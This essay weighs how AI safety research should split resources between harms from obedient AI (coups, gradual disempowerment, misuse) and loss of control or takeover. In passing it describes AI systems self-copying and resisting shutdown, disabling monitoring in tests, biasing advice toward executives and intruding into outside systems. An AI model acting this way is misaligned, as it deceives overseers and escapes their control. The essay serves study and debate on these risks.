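# Harms from obedient AI and the risk of AI takeover: how safety research should divide its resources

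## The two kinds of harm and the resources being divided

AI safety research studies how to prevent two kinds of serious harm from artificial intelligence. People can hurt or dominate others with AI that works exactly as they intend, and AI systems can escape the control of the people who run them. Funders, companies and researchers disagree about how to divide their limited money, staff and computing power between these two dangers.

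Two imagined cases show the difference. In the first, a government replaces its soldiers, police and clerks with AI that carries out every order. When the president loses an election and decides to stay anyway, there are no officers left who could refuse to fire on the crowd and no clerks who could leak the plan. The AI has not malfunctioned. In the second, a company puts an AI to work on its own software, and the AI does something nobody wanted: it copies itself to outside computers, hides the copies from the engineers and keeps running after they try to shut it down. A technique that made AI follow orders more reliably would help both the engineers and the president.

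### Terms

The president has an *obedient AI*, one that does what its operator intends, whether or not that is good for anyone else. The computer scientist Boaz Barak describes a demanding version in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025). Barak's AI follows the intent of its instructions as well as the words, even in new situations, and accurately reports its reasoning and actions to people who probe it. It doesn't have to love humanity, and it can carry out harmful orders.

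Barak thinks researchers can build obedient AI but worries about what governments would do with it. He doubts that any government would willingly deploy an AI that behaved like Edward Snowden, who leaked evidence of surveillance by the US National Security Agency, or Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a missile alarm in 1983 as false, contrary to his instructions. One remedy he suggests is to make government AI obey the constitution and the law before it obeys officials. This leaves open who would enforce that requirement.

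*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system try to do what its designers or users want. Some authors define it more broadly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, measures misalignment against the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on context. The president's AI is misaligned with society's intentions even though it is successfully aligned with the president's. The worry about obedient AI makes sense only under the first, narrower definition.

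*Pre-takeover harm* is harm from AI that is still under someone's control, whether or not a takeover ever happens. It includes *misuse*, where a person or group deliberately uses AI to hurt others, as in fraud or cyberattacks, and *power concentration*, where a small group uses AI to gain power that others can no longer check. The two can overlap, as in a coup. But a company that became impossible to regulate because everyone depended on its product would have concentrated power without obviously misusing AI.

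*Structural harm* is harder to blame on anyone, because it comes from incentives and the interaction of many actors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that analysts were sorting every danger into misuse or accident and so looking only at the last step before the damage. Their historical example is the European railways of 1914. On one prominent reading of the war's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilization, although the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. AI might destabilize nuclear deterrence in a similar way. If it let one state track another's missile submarines, the second state could feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if its motives were purely defensive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest treating a risk as structural if changing any one person's behavior would leave it about the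 same. Google DeepMind has since included structural risk as one of four classes of AI risk, alongside misuse, misalignment and mistakes.

*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act against the will of the people responsible for them and nobody can stop or correct them. *AI takeover* is the extreme case, in which AI systems seize power from humanity. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes takeover from a group of humans using AI to seize power, and from a world that AI has made too complex for people to steer.

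Bales then divides human disempowerment into three conditions. People suffer *domination* when someone or something holds illegitimate power over them, *incapacitation* when they can no longer build a decent life, and *disenfranchisement* when humans as a species stop shaping what civilization does. The president's subjects clearly suffer domination and perhaps incapacitation. But humanity is not disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because the dictator is human and still shapes what civilization does. Whether that makes the outcome any less bad is a moral question, so people who agree on every fact can still rank the two dangers differently.

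### Cases that blur the line

Suppose an engineer secretly trains the army's AI to answer to him alone. The AI obeys him perfectly, but it looks out of control to the generals responsible for it, since it acts against their will and they cannot switch it off. This is not loss of control as defined above, because the engineer can still stop the AI, though perhaps nobody could if he died. An auditor who searches the model for hidden goals does much the same work whether the goal came from the engineer or from an accident of training.

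Milder biases of this sort already exist. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading AI models over 5,757 trials, asking them to recommend investments for a fictional company whose projects cost money up front and paid off later. The results suggest that the models skewed their advice toward the personal incentives of the chief executive they reported to, without being told to do so. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) found that some AI systems play down controversies about their own makers more than those about others. In the investment study, the chief executive benefits, as in misuse, but never asked for biased advice, so the behavior is a small failure of alignment.

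Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) warns that the danger lies in AI doing exactly what people ask, like a genie who grants the wish and ruins the wisher. By Barak's definition, such an AI is not obedient, because it follows the words but misses the intent, and better alignment would fix this. But one of the Brookings examples, a YouTube recommendation system that promoted controversy to hold viewers' attention, could be a case of either obedience or misalignment, and outsiders often cannot tell which. If the company wanted attention and got it, the system obeyed and the harm fell on other people, whereas if the company would have rejected the method, the system was misaligned.

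People can also lose control without any AI rebelling. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption can cause people to lose control even if AI doesn't gain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own influence declines. In the passive case, each system may be doing what its operator wants. *Gradual disempowerment*, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human work and judgment, is a passive loss of control. It is therefore a harm from obedient AI, though its outcome is similar to that of a takeover.

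### "Near-term" is not the same as "structural"

"Near-term" describes when a harm arrives and "structural" describes how it comes about, but people in this debate often use the two words interchangeably for the harms of obedient AI. A structural harm can be decades away, and a single fraudster can cause a near-term one.

"Near-term" is ambiguous even on its own. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found writers using it for at least four different things: whether the AI in question exists yet, whether its effects come soon, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. The same AI can be near-term in one sense and long-term in another. For example, a biased algorithm already in use might entrench an inequality that lasts for generations. This ambiguity has also caused misunderstandings. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned about superhuman AI, the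 computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded with survey data showing that experts did not expect it soon. But according to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon.

The most important distinction for dividing a research budget is probably between harms people can recover from and harms they cannot. Obedient AI and AI takeover can each cause both kinds.

| | Limited, and seen already | Permanent, and still to come |
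|---|---|---|
| **Obedient AI** | A gang uses AI to write scam messages | A ruler with an AI army whom nobody can ever remove |
| **Loss of control** | A model switches off its monitoring in a laboratory test, and researchers catch it | AI systems seize power from humanity |

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) divides the bottom row more finely, rating 12 scenarios from the literature on severity and persistence and grouping them into "deviation", "bounded" loss of control and "strict" loss of control. The ratings are rough because they use economic impact as a stand-in and arbitrary scales from 0 to 100, but they show that a loss of control need not be a global catastrophe.

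Much of the dispute comes from comparing cells diagonally, when a fair comparison stays within a column. The claim that society recovers from harms by obedient AI but would never recover from a takeover is true of scams but not of the irremovable ruler. The claim that harms from obedient AI are documented while takeover is speculation is also true of scams, but the irremovable ruler is speculation too.

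### What is being divided, and by whom

A *research portfolio* is the division of money, people and computing power among lines of safety research. Many people shape it through separate decisions. Philanthropies and governments award grants. Researchers choose their topics, within what employers will pay for. AI companies decide how much of their computing power goes to safety experiments, and legislators and journalists decide which issues to focus on. Some people try to influence all these groups at once. For example, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), partly to inform research funding. Its agenda ranges from cyberattacks and child abuse imagery to loss of control.

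*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes the long quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety as a struggle over scarce resources such as attention, preparedness and funding. The two fields do not correspond exactly to the two dangers. AI ethics has mostly studied injustice and tangible harms, so it covers part of the obedient-AI problem, but fear of an AI-backed dictatorship, another part of that problem, is at least as common among safety researchers as among ethics researchers.

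Viktoriya Krakovna (2018), an AI safety researcher, saw little competition for money or talent between work on present-day AI problems and work on advanced AI. *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* was published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. In it, Krakovna described funding as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much." Donors such as Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker, gave to work on advanced AI because it interested them, and they would probably not have funded present-day problems otherwise. She saw talent similarly, since people who care about social justice and people who care about the far future tend to pick different subjects anyway. She did see competition for media attention, but coverage of superintelligence had been so alarmist that she would have been happy to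 see it stop altogether.

These were one researcher's impressions of a very small field, without figures, and the list did not include computing power. The reasoning about donors still seems right for the field as a whole, but it fails for anyone inside it with a fixed budget. If a foundation has $10 million to give this year, whatever it gives to work on one kind of harm is unavailable for the other, and the same is true of the hours in a researcher's week. A company is somewhere in between, because it could take the chips for more safety experiments from its other safety team or from its far larger effort to make its models more capable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts, so companies have plenty of capabilities resources to draw on.

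*Crowding out* occurs when attention or money for one problem reduces what another receives. Whether it occurs is an empirical question.

A funder also has to consider the *marginal value* of a line of research, which is the good that the next dollar or researcher would do. This can differ a lot from the average good done by those already at work. If 500 people study one danger and 20 study another, a twenty-first researcher in the smaller field may find easy and important questions that nobody has studied, even if the larger field's danger is worse. *Neglectedness*, meaning how little people already spend on a problem compared with its size, is an imperfect clue to marginal value, since a problem may be neglected because nobody knows how to make progress on it.

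### Three ways the two aims can relate

The aims *compete* if progress on one sets back the other. We can test this by imagining that one line of work gets an extra million dollars, or has a technical success, and asking whether the other harm is then worse than it would have been. It could be worse because funding one line of work took money from the other, which is crowding out, or because of the success itself, as when better instruction-following helps the president in the opening example. Funding records can reveal crowding out but not whether a technique helps dictators, so the two need different evidence.

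The aims are *complementary* if a single project reduces both harms. Krakovna's candidates were interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. Other candidates are secure facilities for outside testing and shared reporting of incidents. Claims that a project serves both aims are easy to make and should be checked. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that a safety technique that works on today's systems but fails on more powerful ones can create a false sense of security. Such a project would reduce present harms but make later ones worse.

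The aims are *causally linked* if the level of one harm changes the chance of the other. The thought experiment here holds research fixed and supposes that one harm gets worse, through bad luck or a bad election, to see whether the other becomes more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give an example of how such a link could work. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian it had detected in time, because engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. If obedient AI sharpens a military or commercial race, the people building the next system may likewise disable safety measures, which would raise the chance of losing control. Barak claims more broadly that each crisis, whether from misuse or malfunction, makes the course of AI less stable.

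Work on the two kinds of harm can be related in more than one way at once. A foundation's grant for interpretability might help reduce both kinds while taking money from a program on election fraud, and a rise in election fraud might in turn bring to power a government that has no interest in AI safety. Whether the two kinds of work compete therefore depends on the project, the budget and the harm in question.

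### A short history of the quarrel

In 2018, Krakovna answered a complaint already common among machine learning researchers, that worries about superintelligence distract from real present-day problems such as bias or privacy. The dispute became a public fight in 2023. Prominent researchers and executives, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Yann LeCun, who had shared computing's Turing Award with both men, called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". Critics in AI ethics argued that a focus on improbable catastrophes diverts talent, funding and attention from harms that marginalized people already suffer, which *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls the distraction argument. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*,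 a 2023 essay, described the people who feared extinction as the loudest of three camps.

Since 2025 the debate has shifted toward what could go permanently wrong even if AI does as it is told, a question raised by Jan Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment and, a few months later, by Barak's essay. The question combines the ethicists' interest in power with the safety researchers' interest in irreversible harm, so it does not fit the old division between them. The debate has also reached AI companies, whose leaders hold "competing theories of danger", according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026): Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta fear a small group of gatekeepers, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic fears the spread of powerful capabilities. Both fears are largely about who gets to give the orders. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide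 for the US broadcaster NPR, presents a range of competing voices instead of two sides.

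## The case for working first on harms from obedient AI

People give three reasons for working first on harms from obedient AI. Some think obedient AI could permanently end human influence without any AI rebelling. Some fear that a small group will use it to seize power and keep it. Others give the harms AI is already causing priority over any that are forecast. A person can accept one of these arguments and reject the other two, and each supports funding different research.

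### Permanent harm without rebellion

Why do governments and companies serve ordinary people at all? Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give two reasons. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also cannot run without human labor and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Nobody designed this second safeguard, and it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove it from the economy, culture and the state, and that deliberate control would weaken at the same time. (They use "alignment" broadly, for how far any system, including a whole economy, gives people what they want.)

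In the economy, people earn money by working and spend it on things they want, so companies make those things. Wages have made up around 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Earlier machines left people with something harder to do. A calculator did the arithmetic, for example, but someone still had to know which sum to work out. If AI can do both, wages disappear, and so does most people's buying power. Companies that insist on human review lose to faster rivals. Young people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which speeds up the replacement. In the milder outcome, people live well on dividends or government payments but no longer influence what the economy produces. In the severe one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities.

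Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideologies need people to spread them, so one that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI could remove that safeguard because it can write, recommend and repeat ideas without people. Kulveit and colleagues give the small early example of Sydney, a moody, sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, and their writing entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behavior in other companies' models, such as Llama 3.1. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

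For the state, the clearest example is a government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion from taxes on people's work and spending and $20 billion from taxes on company profits. If it closes universities and jails its critics, and people's taxable income falls by 10%, it loses $8 billion. Now suppose AI does most of the work and revenue has doubled to $200 billion, $10 billion from people and $190 billion from AI profits. The same repression costs the government $1 billion, or half a percent of its budget, while a policy that drives away a tenth of the AI business costs it $19 billion. The government has lost most of its financial reason to care whether citizens are educated, healthy or free to complain.

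Something like this already happens in rentier states, which live on oil or other natural wealth. Kulveit and colleagues note that citizens who pay no taxes take less part in politics, while the government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. There are exceptions, such as Norway, which was an established democracy when it found oil and stayed one. Financial incentives alone therefore don't determine what a government does.

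If the state responded by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, citizens would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues think this is one way the three declines reinforce each other. Another is that companies can use profits from replacing people to lobby governments and shape public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. None of this requires an AI to scheme. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, that the loss of influence could be irreversible and even lead to extinction, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read commentary on AI, agrees, and his *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025) treats this loss of influence as the baseline scenario if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first.

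### Would people with loyal AI advisers let it happen?

The paper set off a long online discussion, in which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised the main objection. Suppose researchers solve alignment in the narrow sense, at little extra cost, so that powerful people can have AI that really works for them. A shareholder could then ask whether a proposed reorganization would leave her powerless, get an honest answer and vote against it. She wouldn't have to coordinate with anyone or care about humanity, because wanting to keep her own power would be enough. Greenblatt expects at least some people to act this way, so some humans would stay in charge. They could also easily afford to keep everyone else alive, since Greenblatt estimates that feeding all humans costs around 1% of economic output today, and it would be a smaller share of a much larger economy.

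A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argued that someone with a "corrigible" AI becomes more capable without handing power to anything else. "Corrigible" here means roughly that the AI acts as an extension of its user.

David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, accepted that Greenblatt had raised an obvious objection which the paper did not directly address. He replied that good advice may not solve problems that require many people to act together. For example, several small states in an arms race might each have a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a treaty, or they might race to make binding threats that rule one out. The weaker states might refuse a complicated power-sharing deal for fear that it would eventually leave them with nothing. Duvenaud thinks the crux is whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together,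 and he says he is not certain.

He also offers an analogy in which monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a human city, and a few humans sincerely represent them. The representatives can foresee what will happen, but they earn less than humans who work for themselves, and their influence shrinks. Governments and companies keep bidding for the land, until even monkeys with investments have to sell and then go broke paying rent.

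Another co-author doubted that AI would mostly work for individuals. Companies and governments develop and deploy AI, and their leaders often serve the institution more than they direct it. An AI loyal to the institution might never tell the chief executive to dismantle it.

Another defender of the paper imagined two rival teams of people and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, while Team B adds that its people must stay in charge. The defender predicted that A would win and that A's people would lose control. Greenblatt answered that if alignment is solved, B's AI can pursue power just as A's does and still let its people decide how to use that power, so B would win almost half the time.

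Greenblatt also considered the case where alignment is not solved. He supposed that B starts anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, with every gap equally likely, and spends a month on alignment research that has a 50% chance of working. B now wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time, and the research works. Its chance of winning falls from 1/2 to 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. But B's chance falls because alignment is unsolved, which is a reason to fund alignment research. The two sides disagree about whether keeping people in charge requires a one-time sacrifice or a continuing one.

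The objection seems strong against the claim that all humans would lose control, but much weaker against the claim that most would. Even if feeding everyone were cheap, the owners of the AI might not choose to do it, and Greenblatt himself said that the typical person should not find his view reassuring. The forecaster Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, complains that "gradual disempowerment" combines several scenarios, only some of which make sense. This exchange supports his complaint, since rule by AI and rule by a few shareholders are different disasters.

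### A possible route, with no known probability

Arguments like this one can show that permanent harm could happen this way, but not how likely it is. Suppose it requires three uncertain steps: AI replaces nearly all human work, institutions stop serving people as a result, and people fail to prevent it. If each step has a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, but if each has a 50% chance, it is only 12.5%. Rentier states offer some evidence about the second step, but the first has never happened, and Greenblatt and Duvenaud disagree about the third.

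Individual researchers' estimates of this risk are personal judgments, not measurements. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity would go extinct by gradually ceding control to AI, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. Duvenaud told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in August 2025 that he put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. By "doom" he meant the destruction of much of what humanity values, which could also happen in ways other than a gradual loss of control. He was giving his own estimate, not his co-authors'.

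Even someone who finds the argument convincing may not know what to fund. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the decline in human influence, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes or whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow. They also propose mandatory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will work harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them. Duvenaud, a co-author of the leading paper on gradual disempowerment, was asked about priorities. He replied that the risk of a "treacherous turn", in which AI cooperates until it is strong enough to rebel, is still underfunded in absolute terms, and that gradual disempowerment is much less "shovel-ready" as a field. So he is not asking funders to take money away from takeover research. He also suspects that the two kinds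 of work need somewhat different skills.

### Power concentration

Greenblatt does worry about people using AI to gain vastly more power than everyone else. This danger is easier to picture than gradual disempowerment, because someone wants it and benefits from it. A ruler also wouldn't need AI to replace all human work, only the jobs whose holders could stop him.

To stay in office without obedient AI, the president in the opening example would have needed thousands of people to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which human security forces restrain a government. Soldiers and police can refuse an order. They also come from the population, so if a government hurts the population too badly, they may stage a coup or decline to defend the government against someone else's. Refusal can also spread, because a soldier has less to fear from disobeying if he expects his comrades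 to disobey too. AI soldiers would have no relatives in the population, and their obedience wouldn't depend on what they expected other soldiers to do.

Officials matter for a different reason. A secret is hard to keep when many people know it. Suppose 100 clerks must know about an illegal plan, and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If AI does the work of 95 of them, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. The numbers are invented, and real clerks influence one another, but a conspiracy becomes safer as it needs fewer people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI officials, if successfully controlled, would not build their own power bases or defy a leader on grounds of conscience, which is an advantage to a ruler.

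Workers can resist as well. A general strike can bring down a government by stopping the economy, but it has little force if AI keeps the power stations and ports running. AI surveillance could also help the state predict a protest and break it up before it grows.

A second mechanism begins inside an AI company or a national AI project. When AI does much of the work of AI research, whoever has the best system can use it to build the next one. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and capability, on some measure, doubles every year. The leader's system is then about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If AI speeds up research until capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes the leader's system 64 times as capable. A gap like that could let one group outproduce its rivals or defeat their cyber defenses, and so turn a commercial lead into political power.

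The arithmetic depends on the follower staying six months behind, but the follower might catch up by stealing the leader's model or copying its methods. The leader also has to turn capability into real power, which may take factories, weapons and the cooperation of people who can still refuse. The lead becomes decisive only if the leader can do this before rivals close the gap or a government steps in. The two mechanisms are more dangerous together, because a leader with obedient AI workers needs fewer engineers who might object.

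No one has yet carried out a coup with an AI army, so this argument, like the first, describes how the harm could happen but not how likely it is. It does, however, rest on the familiar fact that rulers have always needed other people's cooperation, and those people have sometimes withheld it.

It also suggests more definite projects, such as designing military AI that needs authorization from several people before it uses force, building audits that look for hidden loyalties, and, as Barak proposes, making government AI obey the law before it obeys officials. These measures would do little for citizens whose government no longer needed their taxes. Duvenaud thinks that power grabs and gradual disempowerment become harder to tell apart the more slowly events move, and asks whether starting a company or a political party counts as a power grab. Still, safeguards against a coup work by stopping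 particular people, and gradual disempowerment may happen without anyone trying to seize power.

### Present victims and certainty

The third argument rests on present harms rather than predictions. If a biased hiring system rejects a qualified applicant today, she has a complaint against someone, and reducing the chance of a catastrophe in 2040 does not address it. If her case has to wait until the larger danger has passed, it could wait forever, because next year possible extinction will still seem more serious than her job.

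Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, defend a version of this position for AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to a method of ranking risks that they associate with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, and with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. Under this method, even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by all the people who might ever live, outweighs any harm that exists today. Loi and colleagues object that the 1% is the opinion of polled experts, not a frequency like that of a coin landing heads. They also object that the multiplication does not account for rights. In their view, no benefit to some people, however large, cancels the violation of another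 person's basic rights.

Takeover remains a huge risk even if we don't count future generations, which weakens the complaint about including them. A 1% chance of killing the 8 billion people alive today is an expected loss of 80 million lives. Those people also have rights, including a right not to be killed by someone else's experiment. So the case for putting present victims first has to rest on doubting the 1% estimate, or on the idea that we owe more to people we are already wronging than to people we might fail to protect.

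Distrust of speculative probabilities is also a reason to doubt the other two arguments for working on obedient AI, because the permanent harms they describe are speculative too. A funder who insists on documented harm should therefore set those harms aside along with takeover, and pay for work like AlgorithmWatch's own, such as tools for assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights and investigations into algorithmic discrimination. In one project, AlgorithmWatch tested safeguards against election misinformation in Germany and Switzerland and found that they did not reliably recognize regional candidates. Loi and colleagues do connect present harms to long-term risk, arguing that rights violations could erode democracy and leave societies unable to cooperate against existential threats. They suspect that longtermists underrate such chains of events, but say that this suspicion needs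 empirical research.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, puts more weight on certainty than on justice. He sorts risks into "observable" ones (job displacement, bias and power concentration) and "speculative" ones (misaligned superintelligence and AI that keeps improving itself). His table lists no observed impact for either speculative risk. He concludes that governments should concentrate on the observable risks, and that talk of extinction mainly distracts from them. But his figure of more than 300 million jobs "at risk" is a forecast, not a count of jobs lost, so the observable group is partly speculative too. He also rates power concentration as hard to do anything about, which matters to a funder who wants results.

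El Louadi finished his paper in November 2025, and some of its factual premises no longer hold. One was that AI progress had been smooth, with no sudden acceleration. The independent evaluator METR used OpenAI's data to calculate that pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Another premise was that AI does not drive its own improvement. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

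El Louadi also treated misalignment as an ordinary engineering problem that standard techniques were steadily reducing. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, and judged the behavior misaligned.

These events fall well short of a superintelligence that redesigns itself without human help, and El Louadi had conceded that data through 2025 could not rule out a later acceleration. But "none observed" is no longer a good description of the evidence on loss of control, so the argument from certainty has to change. The argument from justice does not, because the rejected applicant has the same complaint however fast AI improves.

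### Resilience as the neglected defense

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take rapid progress seriously but still think alignment gets too much of the attention. They want a broad range of defenses, including alignment, and they call societal resilience, a society's ability to absorb damage and keep working, the most neglected. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, defenses that rely on aligning each model or keeping models away from dangerous people will sometimes fail, and the harm will then depend on how well the hospitals, banks and power grids under attack can withstand it.

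Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) propose such an agenda for US critical infrastructure in *Load-Bearing*. They think companies and agencies in that sector are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks.

The "missing quadrant" belongs to a chart with two axes, one for how seriously people take AI's potential and one for how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable AI and its effects on society. Many AI executives, and some of their fiercest critics, take only the potential seriously and expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Other people see the obstacles clearly but want to preserve existing institutions as they are. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the potential and the obstacles seriously. They give the example of medicine, where clinical trials will still take years even if AI discovers drugs quickly, and ask whether trials could safely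 be made faster.

They also doubt that AI is close to doing open-ended research by itself. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. This is consistent with METR's findings, because AI can speed up well-specified parts of research while people still choose the questions. This kind of partial speedup leaves institutions more time to adapt than a sudden jump to superintelligence would.

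Kapoor and colleagues have just founded a research organization based on these views, so they have a stake in the claim that the area is neglected. Resilience is most clearly useful against harms people can recover from, such as a cyberattack on a hospital. Resilience against a ruler whom nobody can remove would have to mean courts, armies and civil services that remain able to refuse orders.

The resilience agenda conflicts with the argument about gradual disempowerment over whether slow-moving organizations can keep holding back the effects of AI. Kapoor and colleagues expect that they will, and see institutions as a source of stability, though in need of serious reform. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to put slow organizations at a disadvantage until they hand their decisions to AI. For example, an electricity company that keeps enough trained staff to run the grid by hand is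 more resilient but has higher costs. A government can require every electricity company in its own country to keep those staff, but it cannot require this of a rival country.

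## The case for working first on loss of control

Most people who would work first on loss of control accept that obedient AI could do great harm, and some accept that the harm could be permanent. Their reasons for still putting loss of control first range from how bad a takeover would be to how easily a new researcher can find useful work. There is an objection to each reason, usually that it also applies to some harms from obedient AI.

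### No second chance after a takeover

People can correct most mistakes as long as they still run their own society. After an AI takeover, they couldn't correct that mistake or any other. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, calls such a takeover a "one-way transition". If the most urgent danger is the one that would stop people from fixing the rest, safety research should work first on loss of control.

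80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* defines an existential risk as one that could permanently destroy civilization's potential, whether through extinction or "lock-in of a worse future". It explains why permanence matters so much with two imagined nuclear wars, one in which 99% of people die and civilization recovers, and another in which everyone dies. If we count only people alive today, the second war is about 1% worse, but if we count everyone who might have lived later, it is vastly worse.

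A dictatorship that nobody can remove would also lock in a worse future. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, expects that a small group that gained power through AI would use AI to protect its position, so the harm could last a very long time. Gradual disempowerment could be permanent too. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to prioritize takeover over scams and biased hiring, but not obviously over an AI-backed dictatorship.

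One reply is that tyranny leaves at least some humans in charge, and they or their heirs might relent. Commenters in the online debate over gradual disempowerment disagreed about how comforting that is. One argued that humanity's potential would technically survive even if a billionaire killed almost everyone outside his own circle. Another found the idea disgusting.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Oxford group Forethought, accepts that all humans could lose power even if researchers solve alignment, but guesses that this is 10 times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The estimate comes from rough notes he wrote after a couple of days with the paper on gradual disempowerment. Even if it is right, it only supports putting loss of control ahead of gradual disempowerment, not ahead of extreme power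 concentration, which Davidson counts among the likelier dangers.

### Which danger comes first

Suppose a takeover could happen suddenly and within a few years, while people would lose their influence over the economy and the state more slowly. On this view, people should secure control first, because progress on the slower problems, such as a new tax system or a stronger court, would be useless once AI systems had seized power.

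But a danger isn't more important just because it would come first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of a takeover and, if that doesn't happen, a 20% chance that people gradually lose their influence. The chance of avoiding both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Removing either risk would raise it to 80%. Work on preventing either outcome is wasted if the other one happens.

The order matters more if work on the later danger can wait, and Davidson thinks it can. He argues that a takeover might become obvious only when it was too late to stop, and that the AI systems behind it would resist. Gradual disempowerment, in his view, would give people years to study what was happening, with much better AI to help them. He therefore suggests putting off most work on gradual disempowerment. But he considers coups as urgent as takeovers, for the same reasons, so his argument also supports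 some work on obedient AI.

Other harms from obedient AI may also need early work. A race between companies or countries can begin long before any AI could take over, and it affects how carefully people build the systems that might try. Institutions also take years to build. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a period in which AI speeds up its own development and much of science. Governments would then face new problems faster than they are used to, with little time for deliberation or trial and error.

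People might also notice the problem but no longer have the power to fix it. In the comments on Davidson's post, Jan Kulveit used the British tax authority as an example. It still collects money in the king's name, as its predecessors did in the 13th century, but the king no longer has much say over the taxes or how the government spends them. Another commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, and James II was deposed, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual decline. Still, Charles was defeated even though he knew that Parliament was challenging him.

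A third participant explained why protections might need to come early. A pensioner who loses his pension may starve because, unlike a worker who loses her savings, he has no wages to live on. If AI ends most paid work, people will depend on property rights and government payments like the pensioner, and they will no longer be able to strike. They could bargain better for protections while employers still needed their labor.

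### Leaving the rest to aligned AI

The case for leaving other problems until later depends heavily on how much AI will help solve them. Greenblatt argued that if researchers solve alignment, people can ask a capable and loyal AI how to keep their influence. The AI will probably find better answers than today's researchers could. So today's researchers should concentrate on alignment and leave the remaining problems to later researchers, who will have AI to help them.

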